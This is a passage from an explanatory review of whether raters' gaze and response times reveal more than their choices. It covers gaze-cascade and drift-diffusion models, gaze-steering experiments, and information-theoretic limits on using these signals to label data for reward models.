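In both the gait study and the AI image study, the last fixation predicted the choice better than any other gaze measure. This may be because the viewer settles on an option and then looks at it while pressing the key, in which case the last fixation is the same answer recorded a fraction of a second early. Or looking at an option may make the viewer more likely to choose it, in which case gaze contains information about how the viewer reached the answer. The labels would then be affected too, because anything that draws the eye, such as an answer's position or size on the screen, could change which answer a rater picks.

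### The gaze cascade

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, argued that looking helps to create a preference. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive, with no time limit. They then aligned the gaze recordings at the key press and calculated how often people were looking at the chosen face at each moment before it. People divided their gaze evenly at first, then looked increasingly at the face they would choose, reaching 83% when the two faces were about equally attractive.

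Shimojo and colleagues, who named the gaze cascade, explained it as a feedback loop in which people look longer at what they like and come to like what they look at. A slight leaning towards one face would therefore draw more gaze, which would strengthen the leaning until it became a conscious decision. Two of their results seemed to fit this explanation. The drift was larger for closely matched faces than for pairs with an obvious winner, which would make sense if gaze matters most when people have little else to go on. It was also weaker when people had to pick the rounder or the less attractive face. But only five people did each of these tasks, and they were mostly different people each time, so individual habits could explain some of the differences.

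A cascade can also appear without a loop, when looking affects the choice but liking doesn't attract the eyes. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* (Stewart, Hermens and Matthews, 2015) describes simulations by Mullett and Stewart in which gaze moved at random, regardless of preference. The simulated chooser gathered evidence faster for whichever option it was looking at, and stopped when one option was far enough ahead. Just before stopping, it had usually made a run of looks at the winner, because those looks had put that option ahead. A cascade therefore appears when such trials are lined up at the decision and traced backwards.

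### Choosing the one you dislike

If the cascade came from a loop between looking and liking, it should occur only when people judge what they prefer, but later experiments found it in other judgements too. According to Morii and Sakagami (2015), in *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, Glaholt and Reingold found a similar drift in gaze when they asked people to pick the most unusual of several photographs.

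Saito, Nouchi and colleagues (2017), in *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults*, asked four different questions about pairs of computer-generated faces. They analysed data from 15 students and 19 people aged 65 to 74. The table shows how often participants were looking at the face they chose by the time they pressed the key:

| Question | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Which face is more attractive? | 80% | 77% |
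| Which is less attractive? | 70% | 70% |
| Which is more like your own? | 81% | 79% |
| Which is less like your own? | 69% | 72% |

People ended up looking at the face they picked even when they picked it for being unattractive. This is hard to explain with the loop, because looking at the less attractive face should have made it more appealing and therefore less likely to be picked. The drift of gaze toward the chosen face was weaker for that question, as Shimojo and colleagues had found. But it was equally weak when people picked the face less like their own, and gaze otherwise did not differ between judgements of resemblance and attractiveness. Gaze seems to depend more on whether people are judging the presence or absence of a quality than on whether they like what they see.

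The wording of a rating question therefore matters. If a rater has to mark the worse of two chatbot answers, a program that assumes the rater prefers the answer they looked at last will tend to choose the wrong one.

### A model in which looking gives an option more weight

The attentional drift-diffusion model uses two equations to describe how looking influences choice. It belongs to a family of models in which a person adds up noisy evidence from moment to moment until it favours one option strongly enough. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) tested the model on 39 hungry people. The participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs that excluded snacks they disliked. Afterwards, each participant ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

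While the person looks at the left snack, the evidence changes like this:

x_t = x_{t−1} + d(r_left − θ r_right) + ε_t

While the person looks at the right snack, it changes like this:

x_t = x_{t−1} + d(θ r_left − r_right) + ε_t

Here x is the balance of evidence between the snacks, and t is time in milliseconds. The balance starts at 0, and the person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 or the right snack if it reaches −1. The ratings are r_left and r_right, and d sets how fast evidence builds up. The last term, ε, is random noise that changes every millisecond and averages zero.

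The remaining symbol, θ, is the fraction of its value that a snack keeps while the person looks at the other one. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if it is 0, a snack counts only while the person is looking at it. Krajbich and colleagues got the best fit with θ = 0.3, so a snack counts for only 30% of its value while the person looks at the other one. The best-fitting value of d was 0.0002 per millisecond, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02.

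Suppose the left snack has a rating of 4 and the right one a rating of 5. While the person looks left, the balance moves by 0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 5) = +0.0005 per millisecond on average. While they look right, it moves by 0.0002 × (0.3 × 4 − 5) = −0.00076. One trial might go as follows, with made-up but unremarkable amounts of noise:

| Looking at | For | Average movement | Noise | Balance afterwards |
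|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 800 ms | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Right | 500 ms | −0.38 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Left | 700 ms | +0.35 | +0.38 | +1.00 |

After two seconds, the person picks the left snack, even though they rated it lower. They looked at it for 1.5 seconds of that time. If θ were 1, the balance would have moved towards the right snack by 0.0002 per millisecond wherever the person looked. With the same noise, it would have been at +0.23 after two seconds, and the person would still have been undecided.

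Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half of the trials and used it to predict the other half. It reproduced people's tendencies to choose the snack they had looked at last and the one they had looked at for longer. It also offers an explanation for a bias towards the left, which matters for screen layout. People looked at the left snack first on 74% of trials, and those who did so more often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38). In the model, the extra looking causes the extra choices, but a general habit of favouring the left could produce both.

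### Two predictions that failed

All of this evidence is correlational, because people looked wherever they liked. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), one of whom helped create the model, tested the model more severely in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* by reanalysing six earlier food-choice studies, including the original one.

The first prediction follows from multiplying by θ. Looking away from a snack rated 2 takes 1.4 points off its value, while looking away from one rated 8 takes off 5.6. Gaze should therefore have more influence when both snacks are appealing, and the last look should be more closely linked to the choice. Four of the datasets recorded the last look. The link did not grow significantly stronger in any of them as the snacks became more appealing, and it grew significantly weaker in some.

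The second prediction concerns choices that contradict a person's own ratings, as in the worked example. According to the model, the lower-rated snack usually wins only if gaze favours it, so people who choose it should have looked at it for much longer than at the other snack. The higher-rated snack can win without that advantage, so the difference in looking time should be smaller when people choose it. The researchers' simulations of the model showed a clear contrast between the two kinds of choice, but the real data showed no significant contrast in any of the studies.

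Ratings are imperfect, and this may have weakened the second test. Someone who gives crisps a 4 and chocolate a 5 may really prefer the crisps, in which case choosing them only looks like a contradiction. Zylberberg and colleagues raise this possibility. They tried a version of the model in which a snack's value could differ from its rating, but it did no better. Two more elaborate models, in which people direct their gaze to gather evidence efficiently, also failed both tests.

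### A decision before the key press

Zylberberg and colleagues propose a rival, the post-decision gaze model. Evidence builds up as before, but at a rate that depends only on the difference between the two ratings, wherever the person is looking. When the balance reaches a limit, the person has covertly committed to a snack. About a third of a second later, their gaze moves to the chosen snack, unless it is already there. The key press also follows the commitment, usually after a longer delay. The last look therefore tends to match the choice without having influenced it. On some trials the key press comes first, while the person is still looking at the snack they rejected.

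In this model the cascade is an artifact of averaging over many trials. On each trial the eyes jump to the chosen snack all at once, but the time between the jump and the key press varies, so the average rises smoothly.

The model also passes the two tests that the older one failed. Once people have committed to a snack, they look at it regardless of how appealing the pair was or whether the choice agrees with their ratings. It can also explain why, in several experiments, people asked to indicate the snack they did not want looked more at that one, as Saito and colleagues' participants did with unattractive faces.

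If the eyes are simply on their way to the chosen snack, some will arrive after the key press, so the share of people looking at that snack should also keep rising after the press. Most participants did look at their choice more in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before it, and this later looking can't have influenced the answer. However, in these experiments the rejected snack typically vanished once people had answered, so they may have learned to look at the one that would remain.

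Morii and Sakagami's experiments reduce that worry. Both pictures disappeared from the screen before participants answered, but about half a second before they pressed the key, their eyes still drifted towards the side where the chosen picture had been. They had nothing left to inspect there, so the drift seems to accompany the response, though looking at the empty space might have helped them remember the picture.

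The post-decision model also has weaknesses. Zylberberg and colleagues chose the average eye delay of 0.35 seconds because it reproduced the size of the observed effects, so the model predicts the shape of the cascade better than its height. That delay is long compared with the 0.1 seconds or so that monkeys take when they report simple visual decisions with an eye movement. People also choose faster when both snacks are appealing, which the older model explains without extra assumptions. The post-decision model explains it only if evidence about appealing snacks is noisier, which makes the balance reach a limit sooner. Noisier evidence should also make choices less accurate, but other experiments have found that people choose more accurately between valuable items.

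The model fails mainly on the earlier part of the trial. The difference in total looking time between the two snacks predicts the choice better in the real data than in the model's simulations. So does the length of the first dwell, the first unbroken period of looking at one option. People who looked longer at the first snack before turning to the second were more likely to choose the first. The model produces this pattern only when the decision comes during the first dwell. In the real data, it also appeared on trials with two or three dwells (p = 0.013 and 0.026), but not on those with four or five.

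Gaze and choice therefore seem to be connected before the person commits. Looking at an option may add weight to it, as Krajbich and colleagues proposed. People may also linger on an option they are starting to favour, in which case gaze follows a preference that is still forming. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* gives some support to the first explanation. In that brain-imaging study, looking more at an option raised the probability of choosing it and amplified signals of accumulated value in areas at the front of the brain.

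Zylberberg and colleagues combined the two models, so that gaze influences the evidence before the commitment and shifts to the chosen snack after it. The combined model still predicted too much looking at the chosen snack when people picked the one they had rated lower, and too weak a link between the first dwell and the choice. They conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects both the process of deciding and what follows the decision, and that no current model fully describes the mixture.

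### Steering the eyes

Controlling where people look is the direct way to test whether looking changes a choice. Shimojo and colleagues showed two faces alternately on the left and right of a screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, so that people had to keep moving their eyes. People chose the face shown for longer about 59% of the time after six or twelve repetitions, but 51% of the time after two, which was indistinguishable from chance.

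Showing one face for longer didn't seem to create the preference by itself. The preference disappeared when both faces appeared in the middle of the screen, or when people kept their eyes on the centre while the faces alternated beside it. The groups were small, with 10 to 15 people each.

Other attempts produced similar or smaller effects. Stewart and colleagues list an increase of about 10% for food that people had to look at three times as much as its alternative, a 5% bias in an experiment with art photographs, and another experiment with no effect. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments of this kind and described the evidence as "mixed and highly contended". According to Zylberberg and colleagues, the pooled results show that manipulating attention typically moves a 50–50 choice by only 2 to 4 percentage points. An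 effect that small is hard to reconcile with a model in which a snack loses 70% of its value whenever someone looks away. If much of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision, a model that attributes the whole link to looking will exaggerate how much looking affects choice.

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) let participants look wherever they liked and controlled only when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two responses, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Without participants knowing, the computer had picked one at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250, both disappeared and the participant had to choose.

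Twenty people chose the target 58.2% of the time. A second group of 21 could also answer before the prompt, and when they waited for it, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. Participants in the first group said afterwards that they had noticed no connection between their gaze and the prompts. Where they were looking when the prompt came predicted their choice more strongly than how much longer they had looked at the target.

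If three seconds passed without enough looking at the target, the prompt came anyway, but Pärnamets and colleagues left those trials out of their main analysis. According to *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, these trials made up 16% of the total. Someone with a firm opinion against the target may barely glance at it, so excluding these trials removes many in which the participant was going to reject it. The remaining choices would favour the target even if the timing of the prompt had no influence.

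Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018. When they included the trials that timed out, the effect on moral judgements disappeared, though they found an effect on some perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their own result survived the same check.

Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, tried to settle the disagreement. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had held firmer opinions on the statements, so they selected 36 moral statements that divided students almost evenly. They mixed these with 36 other questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. Their 56 participants chose the target at these rates:

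| Trials | Moral statements | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without time-outs | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| Time-outs only | 20.2% | 40.2% |
| All | 52.3% | 49% |

On the other questions, leaving out the time-outs produced an apparent shift of nearly 16 percentage points where there was no effect. These questions were a poor test of the timing, because the only responses were "yes" and "no", which need little looking, and 65% of the trials timed out. For the moral statements, a shift of 2.3 points remained. It was significant in a simple test (p = 0.007) but not in one that allowed for differences between participants and between statements (p = 0.087).

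Falandays and Spivey consider this a successful replication, but the effect is at best very small, about the size of those in the meta-analysis. A larger experiment, reported in *The Power of Attention* (Ghaffari and Fiedler, 2018), had similar problems. The researchers interrupted 116 people's decisions and found that participants favoured the preselected option, but selection effects limited what they could conclude, and they switched to a different design.

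Even a solid timing effect wouldn't prove that looking creates a preference. An undecided person may lean towards one option and then the other, with their eyes following. A prompt that arrives while they are looking at the target would then reach them when they are already leaning towards it. The timing of the prompt would change their answer, but the computer would only be using their gaze to detect which way they were leaning.

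Morii and Sakagami tested more directly whether gaze can be used to control a choice or only to predict it, in two experiments with abstract figures and eight people each. In one, both figures disappeared once the participant had seen each of them and then looked again at a preselected target. Participants chose the target 49.1% of the time. In the other, the figures disappeared as soon as the participant looked again at either one, and 57.5% of the time participants chose the figure they had looked at last. Gaze could help predict the choice, but the researchers couldn't use it to steer the choice. With so few people, the first result doesn't rule out a shift of about two percentage points in the target's favour.

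A shift that small could still matter if it always favoured the same kind of answer. Moving a 50–50 choice to 54% has the same effect on a reward model as raising one answer's score by about 0.16. Orquin, Lahm and Stojić (2021) combined 122 results in *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* and found that visual factors such as position, size and prominence guide the eyes at least as much as cognitive factors such as preferences. Randomising which side each answer appears on does not correct for an answer that attracts more looking on either side, for instance because it is longer or contains a large table.

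### Which gaze measures repeat the answer

The last fixation is the gaze measure most likely to reflect an answer already chosen, especially when people answer in their own time, as they did in the AI image study. The post-decision model explains why the last fixation matches the answer without assuming that gaze affects the choice. In the gait study, where the display time was fixed, the last fixation may sometimes reflect a leaning people had before they committed to an answer.

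Total dwell time also partly reflects the choice itself, because it includes the final second. In the AI image study, people looked at the chosen image for 0.17 seconds longer than at the other. If their gaze rose steadily from an even split to 80% on the chosen image over the last second, that would add about 0.3 seconds to the chosen image's lead. The cascade could therefore account for the entire difference. Removing the last fixation as a feature doesn't solve this if the dwell times still include the final second. A developer would need to cut that second from the recording before calculating any gaze features.

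The gaze data that remain are less likely to be a copy of the choice, but they are also less reliable. Findings on the first dwell conflict. Schotter and colleagues found that people's first dwell was longer on the picture they went on to choose when they were choosing the one they liked, but not when they were choosing the one they disliked. Saito and colleagues found the reverse.

*The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* (Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for caution about any such result. In the study, 21 students chose which of two faces they preferred or which was rounder. The first dwell gaze bias was similar for both questions, but it was significant only for the face that a student looked at second. That makes sense, because people can't compare two faces until they have seen both. The first dwell on the second face may therefore already reflect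 a comparison and, on an easy choice, even include the decision.

The number of times a rater's gaze switches between the options can't show whether they chose left or right, so its link with confidence in the AI image study doesn't simply reflect which option they chose.

Developers could check their measures by asking raters to pick the worse answer in some comparisons and the better one in others. If a measure shifts to the worse answer when raters are asked to pick it, the measure follows the response. If it stays with the answer raters prefer, it may carry some information about their preference that doesn't depend on the key they are about to press. Stewart and colleagues report that Schotter's group found both patterns in one experiment, where early looks lasted longer on pictures people liked and later looks returned more often to the ones they picked.

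## How much can gaze say about the truth once the answer is known?

Gaze predicts what people choose better than it predicts which option is right. Knopp and colleagues found this for all nine people who watched pairs of walking figures. The gap is only weak evidence that gaze adds no information about the truth once the answer is known. A large gap would follow arithmetically if gaze depended only on the choice, but there would still be a gap if gaze carried a good deal of extra information about the truth.

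### If gaze depends only on the choice

Suppose raters see a real clip and a fake one side by side and have to pick the real one. Let T be the side with the real clip, D the side a rater picks, and G the side the rater looks at last. If the truth affects gaze only through the choice, raters who pick the left clip will look left last equally often whether they are right or wrong:

P(G | D, T) = P(G | D)

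Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it T → D → G. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about such chains. In words, no later step can add information about the starting point. In symbols:

I(T; G) ≤ I(T; D) and I(T; G) ≤ I(D; G)

The last look therefore can't carry more information about the truth than the choice does, or more information about the truth than about the choice. The proof starts from two ways of dividing up what the choice and the last look together reveal about the truth:

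I(T; D, G) = I(T; D) + I(T; G | D) = I(T; G) + I(T; D | G)

Because I(T; G | D) is zero in the chain, I(T; D) equals I(T; G) plus I(T; D | G), which can't be negative. This gives the first inequality. The same argument with T and G swapped gives the second.

An illustration of how much information can disappear combines figures from two studies. In *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), viewers judged 66.4% of videos correctly. In the AI image study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the last fixation matched the choice 76% of the time. Neither study could supply both figures, because the first showed videos one at a time, with no alternatives to look between, and the second asked for choices that had no right answer.

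The last look can land on the right option in two ways. Either the rater is right and looks last at the chosen option, or the rater is wrong and looks last at the rejected one:

0.664 × 0.76 + 0.336 × 0.24 = 0.585

The last look matches the choice 76% of the time and the truth 58.5% of the time. It carries about 0.205 bits of information about the choice and 0.021 bits about the truth, a tenfold difference. The choice itself carries only 0.079 bits about the truth, so most of the information about the truth is already missing from the choice.

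### When raters are usually wrong

How well gaze matches the truth then depends on how accurate the raters are. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* involved no eye tracking, but it found that accuracy varied a great deal with the task. In the first experiment, 110 people judged strangers' faces, half of them made with ChatGPT. Their estimated accuracy was 41%, worse than guessing, because they took most of the synthetic faces for photographs. Accuracy was 51% with celebrities' faces, and it rose to 59% when two labelled photographs of the same celebrity appeared beside the face in question.

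Accuracy was higher in a later video experiment. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, had 40 people watch each video twice before judging it, and they were right 78.4% of the time. The table shows what would happen in a paired test at each level of accuracy if the last look matched the choice 76% of the time and depended on nothing else:

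| Source of the accuracy figure | Correct answers | Last look on the right option | Information about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' faces | 41% | 45.3% | 0.006 bits |
| Celebrities' faces | 51% | 50.5% | under 0.001 bits |
| Celebrities' faces beside real photographs | 59% | 54.7% | 0.006 bits |
| Videos watched once | 66.4% | 58.5% | 0.021 bits |
| Videos watched twice | 78.4% | 64.8% | 0.064 bits |

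When raters are right only 41% of the time, their gaze tends to favour the wrong face. A developer who assumed that the last face they looked at was the real one would be wrong more often than right. Gaze still carries as much information about the truth as it would at 59%, because mutual information measures how closely two things are related, regardless of direction. To use that information at 41%, the developer would need some examples with known answers to learn that these raters tend to be wrong.

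### Wrong answers produce the whole gap

When a rater is right, the chosen option and the right option are the same, so the last look matches both or neither. Any difference between how well the last look predicts the choice and how well it predicts the truth must therefore come from wrong answers. In the illustration, that difference is 0.336 × (0.76 − 0.24), or 17.5 percentage points.

"Gaze predicts the choice better than the truth" thus means only that people who answer wrongly look last at their wrong choice more often than at the right option. That leaves plenty of room for gaze to carry extra information. In the next table, accuracy stays at 66.4% and the last look always matches the choice 76% of the time overall. Only the split between right and wrong answers changes:

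| Last look on the rejected option, wrong answers | Last look on the rejected option, right answers | Last look matches the truth | Extra information about the truth, I(T; G \| D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 58.5% | 0 bits |
| 27% | 22.5% | 60.5% | 0.002 bits |
| 35% | 18.4% | 65.9% | 0.023 bits |
| 50% | 10.8% | 76% | 0.130 bits |

The gap closes only in the last row, where people who answer wrongly take their last look at the right option half the time. In the third row, gaze still predicts the choice much better than it predicts the truth, but it adds a useful 0.023 bits of information about the truth to the 0.079 bits the answer provides.

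Gaze adds information about the truth beyond the rater's choice only if I(T; G | D) is greater than zero. A researcher could test this by checking whether people look last at the option they reject more often when that option is the right one. If gaze depends only on the choice, the rate should be the same whether the choice is right or wrong.

A small difference would interest psychologists but be of little use to a developer. In the second row, a rating has a 33.6% chance of being wrong without the gaze data. If the rater looked last at the rejected option, the chance rises to 37.8%, and otherwise it falls to 32.3%.

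### What the gait and video experiments tested

Knopp and colleagues propose that gaze (G) relates to the true answer (T) only through the decision (D), which is the chain T → D → G. They did not test this, because they did not calculate I(T; G | D), the mutual information between the true answer and gaze given the decision.

The lack of a link between gaze and correctness doesn't settle whether gaze adds information about the truth either, because the study recorded the last fixation as left or right. If real clips and mistakes are equally common on both sides, recording gaze this way would hide a link even in the bottom row of the table above, where gaze carries a lot of extra information.

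Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain recordings. Neural activity can carry information about both what an animal sees and what it then chooses, and the two can differ. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) defines a measure called intersection information, the part of the sensory information that also informs the choice. The measure excludes information about the choice that is unrelated to the stimulus, such as the effect of a habitual bias. Gaze can also reflect such a bias, as when a rater who tends to pick the left option looks left while doing so, which reveals the choice but nothing about the truth. Developers instead want to know how much information about the truth is in the gaze but missing from the choice.

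The gait recordings are public, so anyone could run the missing test. They would recode each last fixation as being on the chosen or the rejected figure, predict the true side from the decision alone, and check whether adding gaze improves the predictions on trials not used for fitting. Separate trials are needed because a direct estimate of I(T; G | D) is never negative, so noise pushes it upwards. With 643 trials from one person, chance alone would produce an estimate of about 0.002 bits on average, as large as the real effect in the table's second row.

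The video experiments leave the same question open. If gaze depended only on the verdict, and there were equal numbers of real and AI-generated videos, the difference in gaze between real and AI-generated videos would equal the difference between videos judged real and videos judged AI-generated, multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). That multiplier is 0.33 when viewers are right 66.4% of the time and 0.57 when they are right 78.4% of the time. An effect a third of the size takes about nine times as much data to detect, so it isn't surprising that Shi and colleagues found almost no differences between real and AI-generated videos in the experiment where people saw each video once.

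When people watched videos twice, their gaze did differ between real and AI-generated videos. Their eyes returned to the same places more consistently when the video was AI-generated, and their eye movements on the second viewing were 17% shorter. Shi and colleagues found 18 significant differences between videos judged real and videos judged AI-generated, and 15 of them were also significant when they grouped the videos by what they really were. If gaze follows the verdict, weaker dilution could explain why these differences remained. But the results fit equally well if gaze follows the content of the video and the differences by verdict are the diluted ones. The researchers suggest that AI-generated videos may offer less to come back to, which would support this second explanation.

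As in the earlier experiment, comparing AI-generated and real videos that viewers judged real would separate the explanations, but Shi and colleagues didn't report that comparison. With 763 usable trials and 78.4% accuracy, they would have had only about 165 mistakes to analyze.

GazeEval, a model trained to predict from gaze which videos a new group of 50 viewers would find realistic, was correct for 71.3% of the videos. Always guessing the more common answer would have been correct for about 55%. Because all 300 videos were AI-generated, this result can't be evidence that gaze helps distinguish real videos from AI-generated ones.

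### Mistakes made in doubt

If the test shows that people look at the right option more often after a wrong answer than the choice alone predicts, this may be because people are less sure of themselves when they are wrong. A hesitant rater's gaze may favour the chosen option less strongly, which leaves more looks for the other option, and that is the right one when the answer is wrong.

Papadopoulos and colleagues' data give an idea of the size of this effect. When people pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image 78% of the time if their confidence was low and 82% to 84% of the time otherwise. The difference was not statistically significant, and people reported low confidence on only about ten of their 60 trials. But suppose the difference is real, and people look at the rejected option 22% of the time when unsure and 17% when more confident. If 60% of wrong answers and 20%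 of right answers come from unsure raters, people would be looking at the rejected option in 20% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. Gaze would then lean towards the truth by two percentage points, even though it depends only on the raters' confidence and not on which option is right.

Strictly speaking, gaze does carry extra information about the truth in this example, because it helps to identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. The chain T → D → G is too simple. Gaze follows the rater's belief, including how strong it is, while the decision reveals only which side the belief favours. But a developer could get the same information by asking how confident the rater is. If C is the rater's stated confidence, the more demanding test is whether

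I(T; G | D, C)

is greater than zero. This means comparing right and wrong answers that raters gave with equal confidence. A three-point confidence scale may not be enough, because wrong answers could still come from the more doubtful end of "medium". Matching trials by response time and difficulty as well would help.

Doubt alone can weaken people's tendency to look at the option they choose, but it shouldn't reverse it. If people who answered wrongly looked last at the right option well over half the time, low confidence would be a poor explanation. Smaller effects are easier to interpret when there are more than two options. In the four-quarter memory experiment by Talk and colleagues, general doubt should have spread people's gaze over all three quarters they didn't choose, but they favoured the correct one. The memory test by Henin and colleagues doesn't allow this comparison because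 it had only two options.

Gaze also passes the basic test for missed nodules on X-rays, since radiologists look longer at many of them than at healthy tissue they correctly leave unmarked. Whether it would pass the more demanding test depends on how much of the suspicion behind those longer looks the radiologists could have expressed in a confidence rating.

Differences between the pictures can produce a positive result too. In a study by Wong and colleagues, radiologists had smaller pupils when viewing synthetic X-rays, perhaps because those images were brighter. Pupil size could then help predict which X-rays were synthetic at every level of confidence, even if the radiologists hadn't noticed anything synthetic about them.

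### Looks that cause mistakes

Another complication works in the opposite direction and could hide a real effect. If looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, raters will make some mistakes because their gaze happened to favour the wrong option. They would then look more at the option they chose when they were wrong than when they were right.

Attention can bias judgements that have a correct answer. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) found sizable biases towards the option people attended to in two perceptual tasks. They also produced biases by manipulating attention.

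Even a weak influence of gaze on choice matters here. Suppose an early look is equally likely to land on either option, and raters are right 68.4% of the time when it lands on the right option and 64.4% when it lands on the wrong one. The early look will then have been on the rejected option in 47% of wrong answers and 48.5% of right answers. This 1.5-point lean away from the truth would cancel half of a three-point lean towards it. The problem mainly affects measures from early in the trial, because a look after the decision can't have influenced it.

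The second snack test by Zylberberg and colleagues is the closest thing so far to the conditional test. If the higher-rated snack counts as the right answer, people made a mistake when they chose the snack they themselves rated lower. The extra time they spent looking at the snack they chose was about the same for mistakes as for other choices.

This would happen if looking time depended only on the choice. It could also happen if two effects cancelled out, with the better snack drawing people's gaze on some trials and their gaze causing the mistake on others.

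### How many wrong answers a test needs

Only wrong answers can reveal whether people look at the right option after rejecting it, and good raters don't give many. Suppose the chain predicts that people will look last at the right option in 24% of their wrong answers, and the true figure is 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many wrong answers:

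n = ((1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76) + 0.84 × √(0.27 × 0.73)) / 0.03)² ≈ 1,600

That takes about 4,800 comparisons at 66.4% accuracy. The calculation treats the 24% as known. If the researcher has to estimate it from the raters' right answers, the requirement rises to about 2,500 wrong answers, or about 7,400 comparisons. Splitting the data by confidence would require even more comparisons.

These figures also ignore clustering by person. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the strength of the gaze cascade varied substantially between people, so 20 wrong answers from one rater provide less information than one wrong answer from each of 20 raters. If 5% of the variation in last looks came from stable differences between people, and each rater gave 20 wrong answers, the 1,600 would nearly double. Comparing each person's wrong answers with their own right answers removes much of this problem.

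Wrong answers also cluster on particular pairs. In the experiment with Midjourney images, most of the students who saw a real futuristic building beside a generated ordinary one answered wrongly. If a striking wrong option draws both raters' gaze and their votes, thousands of ratings of a few such pairs would mostly measure how striking those options are. A researcher would need many pairs, ideally with the same pictures as the right option in some and the wrong option in others.

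A larger effect would be much easier to detect. If people looked last at the right option in 35% of their wrong answers, about 130 wrong answers would be enough under the same assumptions. The gait experiment had close to 5,800 trials, which would include about 1,600 wrong answers if participants were wrong 28% of the time. Its recordings could probably reveal an effect that large, but with only nine participants, they would be an unreliable basis for ruling out an effect of three percentage points.

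## What a model learns from signals of what raters believe

Response time is the easiest implicit signal to record, because a rating website can log it without an eye tracker. Psychologists' diffusion models predict how it relates to choice. If raters behave as those models assume, their response times show how much better one answer seems to them than the other. We can then work out what a reward model would learn from those times, including when the rater is mistaken.

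### How speed reveals the strength of a preference

The usual starting point is a simpler version of the snack-choice model that leaves out gaze. The balance of evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards answer A by an average of μ per unit of time. The rater picks A if the balance reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. The drift μ is the difference in value that the rater perceives, so it is positive when A seems better to the rater, whether or not it is.

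To find how often the rater picks A, write x for the balance and P for the probability of picking A. The noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and with that amount of noise the average of e^(−2μx) stays constant while the evidence builds up. It starts at 1, because x starts at 0. At the end, x is +1 with probability P and −1 with probability 1 − P, so

P e^(−2μ) + (1 − P) e^(2μ) = 1

Solving for P gives

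P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, with a score difference of 2μ.

The mean time follows from an even simpler argument. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the choice equals the final balance. The noise averages out to zero, so the average final balance is the drift multiplied by the average time:

mean choice = μ × mean time

The mean choice is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(μ), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The mean time is therefore tanh(μ)/μ, and dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives μ itself. The table shows three strengths of preference, in arbitrary units of time:

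| Perceived difference, μ | Raters who pick the better-seeming answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Raters choose almost unanimously at strengths of both 1.5 and 3, so telling the two apart by choices takes a great many of them. The mean time nearly halves from 1.5 to 3, which makes the difference much easier to detect.

In the Suez example, a rater who thinks the canal opened in 1859 and also likes the prose might have a μ of 1.5 in favour of the false answer, A. Raters like this pick A 95% of the time, and quickly. A rater choosing between two similar poems might have a μ of 0.2 and take much longer. A program that gives fast choices more weight would therefore give more weight to the confident mistake about the canal than to the choice between the poems. The true date can affect μ only if the rater knows something about it.

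### When raters disagree

Most rating datasets pool the choices of many anonymous people. Suppose half the raters of the Suez pair are fooled and have a μ of 1.5, while the other half vaguely remember 1869 and lean towards answer B, with a μ of −0.2. Answer A then gets about 68% of the votes. Someone who had only the votes and assumed that all raters were alike would infer a perceived difference of 0.37 in A's favour. The actual average perceived difference is (1.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.65.

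Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, developed a method that recovers this average even if each person makes only one choice. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took, then average the results. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time would give the wrong average for the mixed group, 0.45. They prove that only one smooth weighting function gives the right average for every mixture of raters. With bounds at ±1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of about 3. The weight falls to about 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit.

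Accounting for how strongly people prefer something is an improvement for matters of taste. If half the readers love one poem and the other half mildly prefer another, counting votes ignores how much each group cares. This is why Echenique and colleagues want the reward model to reflect average preference. But in the Suez example, the same correction raises the false answer's lead from 0.37 to 0.65, because the fooled raters have the stronger preference.

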